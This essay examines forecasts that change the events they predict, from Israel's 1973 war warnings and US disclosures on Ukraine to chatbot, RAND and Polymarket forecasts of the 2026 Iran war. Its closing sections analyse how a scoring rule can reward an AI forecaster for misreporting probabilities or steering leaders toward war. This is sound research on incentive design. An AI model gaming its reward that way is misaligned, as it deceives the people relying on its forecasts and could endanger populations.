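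Dayan and Elazar also believed they would get another warning in time. According to The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment*, they relied on secret taps on Arab communication lines. Suppose, for illustration, that being attacked without the reserves is 50 times as bad as calling them up. A call-up is then worthwhile once the chance of being caught unprepared exceeds 2%. If leaders put the chance of attack at 20% and are 95% sure the taps will give two days' notice, they calculate a 1% chance of being caught unprepared, and they wait. If the taps actually work only half the time, the chance is 10%, and waiting is a serious mistake. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the war for the Israeli government, found no grounds for the absolute guarantee of warning that Zeira had given.

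Elazar was still worried, however. On 5 October he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira thought war extremely unlikely, as INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* describes. Dayan approved the alert but not a call-up of the reserves. The loss of trust after May did not prevent all precautions, but it may have made it harder to argue for calling up the reserves, which was the most expensive one.

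### A forecast of 99%

That night the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, met Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian informant with high-level access in Cairo, in London. Marwan put the chance of an attack the next day at 99% rather than 100% because Sadat could still change his mind with his "finger on the button". The Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* reproduces Zamir's report.

Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at 3:50 in the morning, according to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*, and the army began to call up reservists. The attack began at 1:50 in the afternoon. Israel had ten hours of warning instead of the 48 its plans required. It won the war after almost three weeks of fighting, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

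In the scenario of states A and B, a 99% forecast of war would have led either leader to strike first. Israel's government had such a forecast but rejected a pre-emptive air strike, although the General Staff would have preferred one. The government held back because Israel depended on the United States for weapons, and Dayan and Meir feared that it would not resupply Israel if Israel looked like the aggressor.

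Marwan also suggested that radio and press reports might prevent the war if they proved to the Egyptians, including their commanders, that Israel knew the plan and was ready. Zamir proposed considering this. Meir tried the same idea through diplomacy. According to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, she told the American ambassador that Egypt and Syria should know Israel was aware of their plans. The attempt failed, but it came only hours before the war, so it is weak evidence of what an earlier disclosure would have done.

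### Did Egypt mean to attack in May?

Rabinovich believes Sadat did intend to attack in May and postponed the war because his Syrian partner, President Hafez al-Assad, asked him to. The Soviet Union had agreed to supply Syria with tanks and anti-aircraft missiles, and Assad wanted a few months to bring them into service. If Rabinovich is right, the May warning was correct about Sadat's intentions, and Zeira, who correctly predicted that no war would come in May, was wrong about the reason. Sadat would have postponed the attack even if Israel had done nothing.

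Sadat, however, wrote in his memoir, *In Search of Identity*, that he had not intended to start a war in May and had staged the preparations to deceive Israel. This resembles what Zeira told the ministers in April. But Sadat had an obvious motive for describing a cancelled attack as a clever trick, since the surprise of October had made him famous as a strategist. Zeira had reasoned mainly from Egypt's military weakness, and the same reasoning led him to the wrong conclusion in October.

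The main evidence that the Israeli alert made the Egyptians stand down in May is that they did so soon after Israel began to prepare. Marwan's advice in October supports this a little, since he thought Egyptian leaders might cancel an attack if they learned that Israel was ready for it.

But Marwan also reported that the Egyptians were surprised by Israel's lack of response to their preparations in October. They thought the Israelis might not understand how serious the situation was, or might be confidently waiting to destroy the Egyptian army if it attacked. Sadat attacked even though he could not rule out the second possibility. An Israeli alert in May might not have stopped a leader willing to take that risk in October, although Syria was better armed by then.

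It seems most likely that Sadat postponed the attack because Assad asked him to. None of these accounts cites an Egyptian order calling off an attack because Israel had mobilised. But the alert may also have been a reason, since Sadat might have found it easier to agree to a delay once he had lost the chance of surprise.

### Handel's paradox of the self-negating prophecy

Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, used the Israeli case to describe what he called the paradox of the self-negating prophecy. A state mobilises after learning that its enemy is about to attack. The enemy sees the mobilisation and postpones or cancels the attack. Afterwards it is very hard to know whether the mobilisation was justified, because the attack that would have proved the warning right did not happen. Avi Shlaim had similarly argued a year earlier, in a passage that Betts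 quotes, that an intelligence service that prevents a war by predicting it succeeds through "the falsification of its predictions".

When a defender mobilises after a warning and no attack follows, the absence of an attack can be weak evidence that none was planned. Suppose this defender receives a warning and mobilises in 100 crises. The enemy has planned an attack in 50 of them and calls off 60% of those attacks. Then 20 crises end in an attack and 80 end without one, including the 30 in which the enemy called off its attack. An observer who sees no attack should therefore lower the chance that one was planned from 50% to 30/80, or 37.5%.

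In general, if the chance of a planned attack was r before the quiet period, and the enemy calls off a planned attack with probability d when the defender mobilises, the new estimate is

rd / (rd + 1 − r).

With r at 50%, the result depends entirely on d:

| Chance that a planned attack is called off | Estimate, after a quiet period, that an attack was planned |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
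| 60% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 47.4% |
| 100% | 50% |

The absence of an attack after a country mobilises disproves the warning only if mobilising never leads the enemy to call off an attack. If mobilising always does, an observer learns nothing from the quiet, because no attack would come whether or not the enemy had planned one.

Even if an attack was planned, the alert may not have been what prevented it, because Assad's request could have stopped it without any Israeli alert. Suppose that 20% of planned attacks would be called off anyway, and that mobilising raises this to 60%. Then of the 80 quiet crises, 50 had no planned attack, 10 had one that the enemy would have dropped anyway, and 20 had one that the alert stopped. The alert made no difference in three-quarters of the quiet crises. Mobilising would usually look wasteful, but it would have reduced the number of wars from 40 to 20.

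### How a quiet month weakens the next warning

Leaders judge both the warning and the people who give it. Suppose a government cannot tell whether its warning staff are good or poor, and thinks both equally likely. An attack is planned 80% of the time when good staff raise an alarm, but only 20% of the time when poor staff do. The government mobilises at each alarm, which again stops 60% of planned attacks.

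After one alert with no attack, a government that allows for deterrence should estimate a 42.5% chance that its staff are good. A government that treats the lack of an attack as proof that none was planned would estimate only a 20% chance. The table shows how strongly each government would then believe the next alarm.

| Quiet alerts so far | Chance of a planned attack at the next alarm, allowing for deterrence | The same chance, treating quiet as disproof |
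|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 45.5% | 32% |
| Two | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| Three | 37.3% | 20.9% |

Because of this mistake, the warning staff lose more trust after one quiet alert than they should lose after three. It also shifts authority to whoever said nothing would happen. Zeira gained authority this way in May, although his forecast and Elazar's both implied that a quiet month was likely once Israel had mobilised.

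Sceptics have a further advantage because most years pass without a war. Betts retells a story about a retired British Foreign Office researcher who had served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worriers told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. His record was excellent by a simple count, but his two errors were the world wars.

Some loss of trust is reasonable, as the middle column shows. Handel advised armies to mobilise when in doubt, even at very high cost, and to guard against the loss of alertness that frequent mobilisations bring. He also wanted them to develop detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, such as the behaviour of foreign advisers and simultaneous mobilisation by more than one enemy. In October, Soviet advisers were leaving and both Egypt and Syria were massing forces. A staff that had agreed on such criteria in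 June could have checked these signs against them and relied less on what had happened in May.

His advice suits a defender who can mobilise without frightening the other side into attacking first, which is not possible between all rivals. Following it can also become a habit. Nizamis argues that the shock of October 1973 left Israeli leaders so determined never to be surprised again that they came to exaggerate threats, above all from Iran.

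### When deterrence becomes an excuse

A forecaster who is always wrong can also say after every quiet month that the alert scared the enemy off. If mobilising always stopped planned attacks, counting attacks could not refute this claim, because someone who raised a false alarm every spring would have the same record as someone who foresaw a real attack every spring.

The excuse becomes weaker with repetition if mobilising sometimes fails to prevent an attack. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be as good as the staff in the last example or to be useless, with alarms that are never right. No attack would follow 68% of the good forecaster's alarms and all of the useless one's. Five alarms in a row without an attack would reduce the chance that the forecaster is good from 50% to about 13%. But five mobilisations may take many years, and methods that need many forecasts are of little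 use for judging one month in 1973.

Judging a single case requires evidence from outside the forecast and its outcome. Grabo, who wrote *Warning Intelligence* after three decades as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, observes that analysts can rarely prove a forecast averted disaster. Captured plans are one possible source of proof. Suppose that investigators would find a dated attack order 40% of the time if an attack had been planned, but something that looked like one only 5% of the time if it had not. Finding such an order would raise the estimated probability that an attack had been planned from 37.5% to about 83%. An undated plan would be much weaker evidence, because armies write plans for wars they never intend to start.

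Even a dated order would not show why the attack did not happen. The order to stand down would be the most useful document for that. If Egyptian commanders issued it before they learned of Blue-White, the Israeli alert cannot have caused it. If they issued it afterwards and gave Israeli readiness as the reason, that would be strong evidence that the alert deterred the attack. Historians could test the rival explanation in the same way, using records of Assad's request and of the Soviet deliveries to Syria.

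Later testimony is easier to obtain but harder to trust, as Sadat's memoir shows. It deserves more weight when it goes against the witness's interest, or when witnesses who had no chance to agree on a story give the same account. Israeli generals could have looked for some of this evidence in the summer of 1973, for example by asking their sources in Cairo why the army had stood down.

A warning can be partly judged even when no one knows whether it was accurate. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, separates the quality of the analysis from how well the warning reached decision-makers and how willing they were to act on it. The May warning reached Israel's leaders and they acted on it, so it succeeded in those last two respects whether or not Sadat intended to attack. In September King Hussein's warning reached Meir herself, but Israel did not begin to call up its reserves until the morning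 of the attack, eleven days later.

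## Forecasts published before the wars in Ukraine (2022) and Iran (2026)

Israel's leaders kept the warnings of 1973 almost entirely secret. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States published much of what its intelligence agencies had learned, partly to try to prevent the war. Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, the public forecasts came from chatbots, researchers and gamblers.

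### American warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

By October 2021 American intelligence agencies believed that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. The first warnings were private. In early November the CIA's director, William Burns, flew to Moscow, where he told senior officials, and Putin by telephone, what an invasion would cost Russia. American officials also briefed NATO allies that month, and several of them had doubts. The public disclosures came next:

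- On 3 December The Washington Post, citing American officials and an intelligence document, reported that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022.
- On 14 January the White House said that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own proxy forces in eastern Ukraine, as a pretext for invading.
- On 22 January Britain named a Ukrainian politician whom, it said, Moscow was considering as the head of a pro-Russian government.
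- On 3 February American officials described a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and with actors playing mourners.
- On 11 February the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said an invasion could begin any day, even before the Winter Olympics in Beijing ended on 20 February.
- On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade.

Russia denied any such plan, and invaded on 24 February.

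A week before Russia invaded Ukraine, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one". He added that the United States would be relieved if Russia changed course and proved the predictions wrong. Blinken hoped the forecast would be self-negating. American officials also wanted to discredit any pretext before Russia could use it, and to give allies time to agree on sanctions.

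The disclosures created little of the risk of pre-emption that states A and B faced. Ukraine had nothing to gain by attacking Russia, and Biden had said in December 2021 that he would not send American troops to fight in Ukraine. But by saying so, he also gave up the threat most likely to deter Putin.

People without access to the intelligence had reason to be sceptical. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) reports that only 17% of international crises since 1945 reached full-scale war. Crises that began with non-violent military moves, such as mobilisations, led to serious clashes or full-scale war about 19% of the time. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, later told Le Monde that French intelligence had expected Russia to choose another option because conquering Ukraine would cost so much. Israeli military intelligence had reasoned similarly about Egypt in 1973. The Americans had evidence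 of Russia's plan, but they could not show most of it without exposing their sources.

### President Zelensky's objection

On 28 January 2022 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained to foreign reporters that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. Ukraine's currency had weakened, and some embassies were sending staff home. Zelensky said that Ukraine had lived with the danger of war for years and that instability inside the country was also a great risk.

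In August 2022 Zelensky told The Washington Post that openly warning the public would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month starting the previous October, and that Russia would then have taken the country in three days. He was defending a disputed decision, and nobody can check what would have happened. Many Ukrainians replied that they could have moved their families or stored supplies if the warning had been clearer. Ukraine began calling up reservists only in the two days before the invasion.

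The response curve leaves out this kind of harm because it shows only the probability of war. A forecast can drive investors out of a country and residents out of its cities even if it doesn't change that probability. Ukraine would have suffered this harm whether or not Russia invaded, while the United States, which decided what to publish, suffered little of it.

### Did disclosure delay the attack, spoil pretexts or unite allies?

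The evidence that disclosure delayed the invasion is weak, and no published Russian order shows that it did. In mid-February many news outlets named the 16th as the likely date. Russia did not invade that day, and its foreign ministry mocked Western war propaganda. Putin may have moved the date because the Americans had revealed it, or the date may have been wrong. Russia may also have waited for the Olympics to end. The New York Times reported in March 2022 that Chinese officials had asked Russia not to invade before then. It cited a Western intelligence report, and China denied the story. The invasion came four days after the closing ceremony.

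The evidence about pretexts is better. On 18 February the leaders of two Russian-backed regions in eastern Ukraine announced urgent evacuations, but data in the video files showed that they had recorded the announcements two days earlier. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, consulted experts about a supposed roadside bombing, and they said a skull at the scene had cuts that looked like those made in an autopsy.

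The disclosures did not stop Russia's side from staging incidents, but few people outside Russia believed the incidents were real. The American warnings probably helped, because journalists were already looking for fakes, though some of the staging was so clumsy that journalists might have exposed it without the warnings. The elaborate film that the Americans described on 3 February never appeared. Publicity may have stopped it, Russia may have dropped it for another reason, or the American report may have been mistaken.

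The claim about allies is the strongest of the three, although some of the effect it attributes to publicity came from private briefings. Within a week of the invasion, Western governments had frozen much of the Russian central bank's reserves and agreed to cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main international payment-messaging system. Officials had spent months preparing sanctions, which they could hardly have done without sharing intelligence. But they could have prepared them in secret, and an invasion on this scale would have brought the allies closer even without any warning. Publicity probably had more effect on voters, who had heard Russia's denials and then saw the predicted attack happen.

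### Four chatbots name a date for war with Iran

The United States was one of the attackers in the Iran war and did not want to publish its plan, so outsiders had to rely on public signs. American forces were gathering in the Middle East, President Trump had given Iran 10 to 15 days from 19 February 2026 to make a deal, and talks were due in Geneva on 26 February.

On 25 February, The Jerusalem Post published a test of four chatbots. It had asked each for the exact day the United States would attack Iran, then pressed them to narrow their answers. The newspaper said it was testing how the systems behaved under pressure, not predicting an attack.

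| Chatbot | First answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to name a date | 7 or 8 March |
| Gemini | A list of diplomatic events to watch, with no date | Between the evenings of 4 and 6 March |
| Grok | 28 February | 28 February |
| ChatGPT | 1 March | 3 March |

Claude first responded with a warning that any specific date would be made up. When pressed further, it estimated a 40% to 45% chance of a limited strike followed by a pause, and finally chose a weekend. Grok gave a date that depended on the Geneva talks failing. The Jerusalem Post noted that the answers became more specific under pressure although "nothing in the real world became clearer".

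The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. People quickly spread the claim that Grok had predicted the war, especially on X, the social network linked to Grok.

One correct date is weak evidence of skill, because all four chatbots had the same public deadlines to work from, and those deadlines pointed to the same fortnight. Their first and later answers together covered every day from 28 February to 8 March except 2 March, so an attack on almost any day of that period would have matched one of their answers. If the attack had been equally likely on any of 15 days, and each chatbot had picked a different day at random, the chance that one of them was right would have been 4 in 15, or 27%.

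Grok's second answer adds little to the first because both relied on the same deadlines. A date alone also doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. A chatbot that gives 28 February a 12% chance, and every other day a lower one, will name the same date as a chatbot that gives it 90%. To measure skill, a tester would need the probability each chatbot gave for every day, before anyone pressed it, in many crises.

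### Did anyone in government use the forecasts?

Nothing published shows that a decision-maker used the chatbots' dates. The Jerusalem Post's report after the attack cites an Israeli defence official who told Reuters that planning had taken several months and that planners had fixed the launch date weeks in advance. If so, an article of 25 February cannot have determined the date. The leaders could still have cancelled the attack in the last three days before it, but there is no sign that a chatbot's answer affected their decision to go ahead.

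Israel called the attack pre-emptive, but a date fixed weeks ahead fits poorly with that description.

AI played a large part in the fighting. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on a system called Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Using AI to carry out a decision to attack is not evidence that an AI forecast prompted the decision.

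Iran's leaders could read the forecasts too, but they were already responding to visible American forces and public threats. News reports from February described Iran building concrete shields at nuclear sites and loading oil onto ships in case of strikes. Another forecast based on the same public facts would probably have changed little.

### "When AI Navigates the Fog of War"

The most systematic test of AI forecasts of the Iran war came in March. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. For each moment, they gave five language models up to 120,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier news and asked them questions about what would happen next. Of these questions, 42 could be checked against later events. Each model answered each question once, with a probability.

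One question for 27 February, the day before the attack, was whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory. The five models gave probabilities from 75% to 90%, averaging 81%. There are reasons to discount these forecasts, even though they are impressive next to Rao's 19% for crises that begin with military moves.

The researchers questioned the models after the war had begun, relying on the models having finished training earlier and on news that carried the right dates. Some later news seems to have reached the models anyway. When Claude answered a question about whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes, it mentioned Iran's new supreme leader, whose appointment the study dates to 3 March. This may have happened because news sites often update an article but keep its original date. Another question for 27 February referred to the announcement of Operation Epic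 Fury, the American name for the campaign that began the next day.

The models' confidence could also have come from the news they read, which included an estimate from 18 February of a 90% chance of military action. One model quoted that estimate in a later answer.

Their answers were not always consistent. Three of the models put the chance of strikes at 75% or 80%, but when asked separately, they gave a 60% or 65% chance that the United States would prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action. The questions were loosely worded, but a leader who had asked only the second would have got a very different impression from one who had asked only the first.

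Across all 42 questions, the models scored 0.72. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Answering 50% every time would score 0.50. The models did best on economic questions (0.79), such as whether gas prices would rise, and worse on political signals and the spread of the war to other countries (0.67 for each). On average they gave an 82% chance that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, but it had not done so by the study's cutoff.

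This way of scoring also rewards exaggeration. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.80. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the score, and they treat the numbers as secondary to the models' reasoning.

### RAND's estimate for Iran

RAND completed its own AI system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, in February 2026. Its published estimate for Iran concerns what would follow the attack. For *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), The Economist asked RAND in May to run the system on the prospects of Iran's government. The system estimated a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. Many experts would have given a lower figure. The system had no classified intelligence, and RAND staff did not check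 its inputs or its answer, though they would have done so for a government client.

Bettors thought the regime's collapse less likely than RAND did. *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (Arab News, 2026) reports that on the day of the attack, the betting site Polymarket showed a 55% chance of collapse by the end of 2027. By 8 June the figure had fallen to 13%. Consistent bettors would then have put the chance of collapse by the end of 2026 at 13% or less, since the longer period includes the shorter one. RAND's figure may be higher partly because it was published earlier and its question was broader, covering the regime's replacement as well as its collapse.

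A forecast of revolt can also change events. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that such predictions will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance, whether or not the predictions are sound. A crackdown might prevent the revolt or provoke it. He also finds current models unreliable at predicting new conflicts, as opposed to the course of existing ones. When the UN's migration agency forecast how many Somalis would have to leave their homes, it published the results with less geographical detail than it had, as a precaution.

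On an earlier question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025), 90 human forecasters put the chance of a US strike before August 2025 at 92%. The question opened on 18 June, when Israel was already bombing Iran, and RAND settled it as "yes" five days later. The 92% was the last figure before the question closed, so it may include forecasts from people who had already heard about the strike.

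### How a bet can reveal a secret attack

Unlike a chatbot's forecast, a betting market's price can reflect secret information, because people who have it can make money by trading on it. On Polymarket, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 17 cents implies a probability of about 17%. Quartz reports that people traded more than $529 million in contracts on the timing of American strikes on Iran and the fate of its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

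Six new accounts made a total of about $1.2 million by betting that the United States would strike Iran by 28 February. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes one of them, "Magamyman", which placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. According to The New Arab, one of the account's bets at that price was for $32,000.

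Such a bet buys about 188,000 contracts. Someone who believes the 17% expects only to break even, while someone who knows that the attack is coming expects to receive $188,000, a profit of $156,000. Buying on this scale normally raises the price, because sellers ask for more as contracts run short. The public probability therefore moves towards the truth, which is why many economists like these markets, but the country about to be attacked can see it too.

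Suppose an Iranian analyst had accepted the market's 17% and then noticed large bets from new accounts. If such bets appear before 30% of attacks but on only 2% of ordinary nights, the analyst's estimate should rise to 75%. That would justify moving leaders into shelters, and it is well above the 40% at which the leaders of A and B would strike first.

Insiders have a reason to hide what they know, because they want to buy at a low price. The price was still 17% little more than an hour before the news broke, so it gave almost no sign of the attack. The new accounts were the better clue, but the reports of them date from after the attack, and none contains any sign that Iran noticed in time.

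If armies watched these markets, they would also have a reason to manipulate them. A government could bet on a war it did not intend to start in order to frighten a rival, or bet against one it was planning in order to reassure the rival. A few hundred thousand dollars is a small sum in a military budget. If this became common, large bets from new accounts would be a less reliable sign of a coming war.

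A bet on the war could also give an official a personal stake in whether it happens. The forecast would then affect the decision even if no leader looked at the price.

### What prosecutors and officials have said

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for signs of inside information, such as unusually large bets placed just before an event. The suspicious bets won 69.9% of the time and earned about $143 million more than expected. But Mitts and Ofir used profit as one of the signs to select these bets, which pushes up the win rate, and they say they cannot rule out coincidence or see what any trader knew. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found in *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) that long shots in military markets won 52% of the time. Long shots should usually lose, so this also suggests inside knowledge,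 though it does not prove it in any one case.

In February 2026 Israel indicted a civilian and a military reservist for bribery and obstruction of justice over Polymarket bets based on classified information (Michigan Public, 2026). The authorities did not disclose which bets, but a month earlier Israel's public broadcaster had said that investigators were examining bets on Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran.

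In April American prosecutors charged a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke. Bloomberg's *Insider Trading Cases Threaten Reckoning for Prediction Markets* (2026) says that he allegedly used classified intelligence to win more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The government's theories are commodities fraud and wire fraud, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026). The case will test how the law applies to such bets. Mitts and Ofir had warned a month before the charges that securities law probably does not cover bets on wars, and that a wire fraud charge requires the stolen information to have had commercial value to its owner, which a military plan may lack.

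The New Arab wrote that nobody had identified or charged the traders who bet on the February attack. Senator Chris Murphy accused people around President Trump of profiting from the war and promised a bill to ban such bets, but Asia Times found no concrete evidence that officials or their staff had placed the bets on the attack. Well-timed bets from new accounts continued into April, when Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported more than $170 million in wagers on a ceasefire.

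### Why a war that follows a forecast may have another cause

Of the forecasts published before the two wars, only the American disclosures were an attempt to prevent one.

| Forecast | Aim | Who could have reacted | Evidence of an effect on the decision for war |
|---|---|---|---|
| American disclosures on Ukraine | To deter Russia, expose pretexts and prepare allies | Russia, Ukraine, allies and voters | No clear evidence of a delay; none that they prompted the invasion |
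| Chatbots' dates for a strike on Iran | To test the chatbots | Anyone who read the newspaper, for three days | None |
| Polymarket prices on a strike | Profit | Anyone watching the market, including Iran | None |

The study by Li and colleagues and RAND's estimate for Iran appeared after the war had begun, so neither could have affected its outbreak.

Forecasts preceded both wars, as one would expect even if they had no effect, because people publish warnings mostly when war is already likely. Suppose forecasters issue warnings in 800 of 1,000 dangerous crises, each with a 60% risk of war, and in 100 of 1,000 mild ones, each with a 5% risk. If the warnings change nothing, war follows 54% of the crises with a warning and 15% of those without one. If every warning reduced the risk by a quarter, war would still follow 40% of the crises with a warning, so a simple comparison of the two rates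 would make the warnings look harmful.

Russia was massing troops before the Americans made their forecast public, and the planners of the attack on Iran had reportedly chosen their date weeks before anyone asked Grok for one. A forecast cannot have caused preparations that came before it. It could still have affected whether the leaders went ahead, but historians would need records of what Putin, Trump and Israel's leaders read and discussed in the final days before each war to find out.

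## Rewarding honest forecasts when forecasts change events

Developers need a way to grade forecasts, both to train an AI forecaster and to decide whether to trust it. The usual grading methods are designed for forecasts that don't affect the event. In a crisis like the one between A and B, these methods can reward a forecaster for announcing a false number, or a true one that brings about a war.

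### The Brier score

The best-known way to grade a forecaster is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average of (o − p)², where p is the announced probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who announces a 20% chance of war scores 0.04 if there is no war and 0.64 if there is.

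Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability of war is q, and that the announcement won't change it. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The announcement affects only the term (p − q)², so the forecaster does best by announcing q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% has an expected loss of 0.16 if she announces 20%, 0.17 if she announces 30% and 0.20 if she announces 0%. A scoring rule is called *proper* if forecasters do best by announcing what they believe. The score that Li and colleagues used for the Iran war is not proper, so it rewards exaggeration.

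Developers now use proper scoring rules as rewards when they train language models to forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026) does so, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares the effects of different rules. In one common method, the model sees only evidence from before a cutoff date, and its reward depends on what happened afterwards. The model's answers can't have changed those events, so honest forecasts get the highest expected reward during training. This may no longer be true once governments read the forecasts, because the forecasts can then affect the events they predict.

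Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that John McCarthy stated this condition in 1956, when he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event.

### The best-scoring announcement for A and B

In the crisis between A and B, the chance of war depends on the announcement, so f(p) takes the place of q. The expected loss becomes

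f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The term (p − f(p))² measures how wrong the announcement is. The term f(p)(1 − f(p)) measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the leaders have reacted. This second term is largest when the risk of war is 50%, and zero when war is certain or impossible. An influential forecaster can lower its loss by reducing either term.

| Announced | Actual risk afterwards | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
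|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 14.3% | 0 | 0.1224 | 0.1224 |
| 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.0123 | 0.0988 | 0.1111 |
| 30% | 8% | 0.0484 | 0.0736 | 0.1220 |
| 52% | 52% | 0 | 0.2496 | 0.2496 |
| 88% | 88% | 0 | 0.1056 | 0.1056 |

The forecaster gets the lowest loss on the curve, 0.1056, by announcing 88%. War then has an 88% probability, more than four times the baseline risk. The best of the low announcements is 22.2%, with a loss of 0.1111.

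The margin is small. If allies restrained the leaders slightly more often, so that the highest risk on the curve was 87% instead of 88%, announcing 87% would lose 0.1131 and the forecaster would do better by announcing 22.2%. The Brier score favours whichever outcome the forecaster can make more certain, whether war or peace, and it treats a 12% risk of war and an 88% risk as equally uncertain.

No system could learn this preference by trial and error in real crises. Losses vary so much between crises that it would take about 12,000 crises with each announcement for the difference in average loss to reach two standard errors. An AI would have to work out how the leaders will react, or carry over a habit from a field with many more trials, such as financial markets.

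### Misreporting and steering

A forecaster that announces 22.2% is misreporting, because the actual risk is then only half that. The honest low announcement is the fixed point at 14.3%. Raising it by one point creates an error of 1.4 points, which adds about 0.0002 to the forecaster's loss. But it also lowers the risk of war by 0.4 points, which reduces the loss from uncertainty by about 0.0029, almost 15 times as much. Further exaggeration keeps reducing the total loss until the announcement reaches 22.2%.

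A forecaster that announces 88% is reporting honestly, but it is also steering events. Of the three honest announcements, it chooses the one with the most predictable outcome, which is also the worst outcome for A and B.

The misreporting here lowers the risk of war to 11.1%, compared with 14.3% after the honest announcement. Steering is far more harmful, and a reviewer who checks only whether forecasts are honest will never notice it. A scoring rule that guaranteed honesty would therefore prevent the misreporting but not the steering.

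### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Misreporting can do much more harm in other cases. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the risk of war f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so each extra percentage point in the announcement raises the risk by half a point. The only fixed point, and so the only honest announcement, is 60%, which has an expected loss of 0.24. Announcing that war is certain raises the risk to 80% but has an expected loss of only 0.20, the lowest available.

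Oesterheld and colleagues study a forecaster that knows the response curve and announces whatever number has the highest expected score. They prove that for every proper scoring rule that makes honesty the only best answer when forecasts have no influence, there is a response curve with a single fixed point where the forecaster scores better by announcing a number other than that fixed point.

These cases are also typical. If one draws a smooth response curve at random, then under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring announcement is almost never a fixed point, unless it is 0% or 100%. For the Brier score, a little calculus shows why. Any best announcement between those extremes satisfies

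p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response curve. The error vanishes only if the curve is flat at that point or the announcement is exactly 50%. For A and B, the slope at 22.2% is −0.4 and the distance from 50% is −27.8 points, which gives the error of 11.1 points.

The same relation limits the error. With the Brier score, the error can't exceed the steepest slope of the curve multiplied by the announcement's distance from 50%, so it is never more than half the steepest slope. If an extra percentage point in the announcement moves the actual risk by at most a fifth of a point, the forecaster will misreport by at most 10 points. The guarantee is therefore weaker the more strongly leaders respond to the forecast.

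Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions with straight response curves, the worst errors reached this limit for every slope up to one half. For questions with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random response functions and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. The average error was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were larger than 0.138, or about 10 points.

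These were random linear functions, and nobody knows how closely real governments resemble them. The simulations show that substantial errors don't require unusual reactions.

### An almost honest scoring rule and its price

For a question with only two outcomes, a designer who knows the steepest possible slope can make the misreporting as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential scoring rule. One version pays the forecaster

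e^(Kp) × (1 + K(o − p)),

where K is a number that the designer chooses. The error is then at most the steepest slope divided by K. The steepest slope in the scenario is 2, so a K of 100 keeps the forecaster within 2 points of the truth.

But with this rule, the same misreport reduces the forecaster's reward by about 17 million times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps forecasts this accurate has stakes that vary exponentially. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for being careful in one case and a few cents in another, and an AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes were small.

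The rule also does nothing to prevent steering. It gives the largest reward at the highest fixed point, which for A and B is the 88% risk of war. The designer could reverse this by applying the same formula to the probability of peace, and the forecaster would then do best near the 14.3% risk of war. But accuracy would then affect the reward least where war is most likely, so the forecaster would have almost no reason to be accurate in the most dangerous crises.

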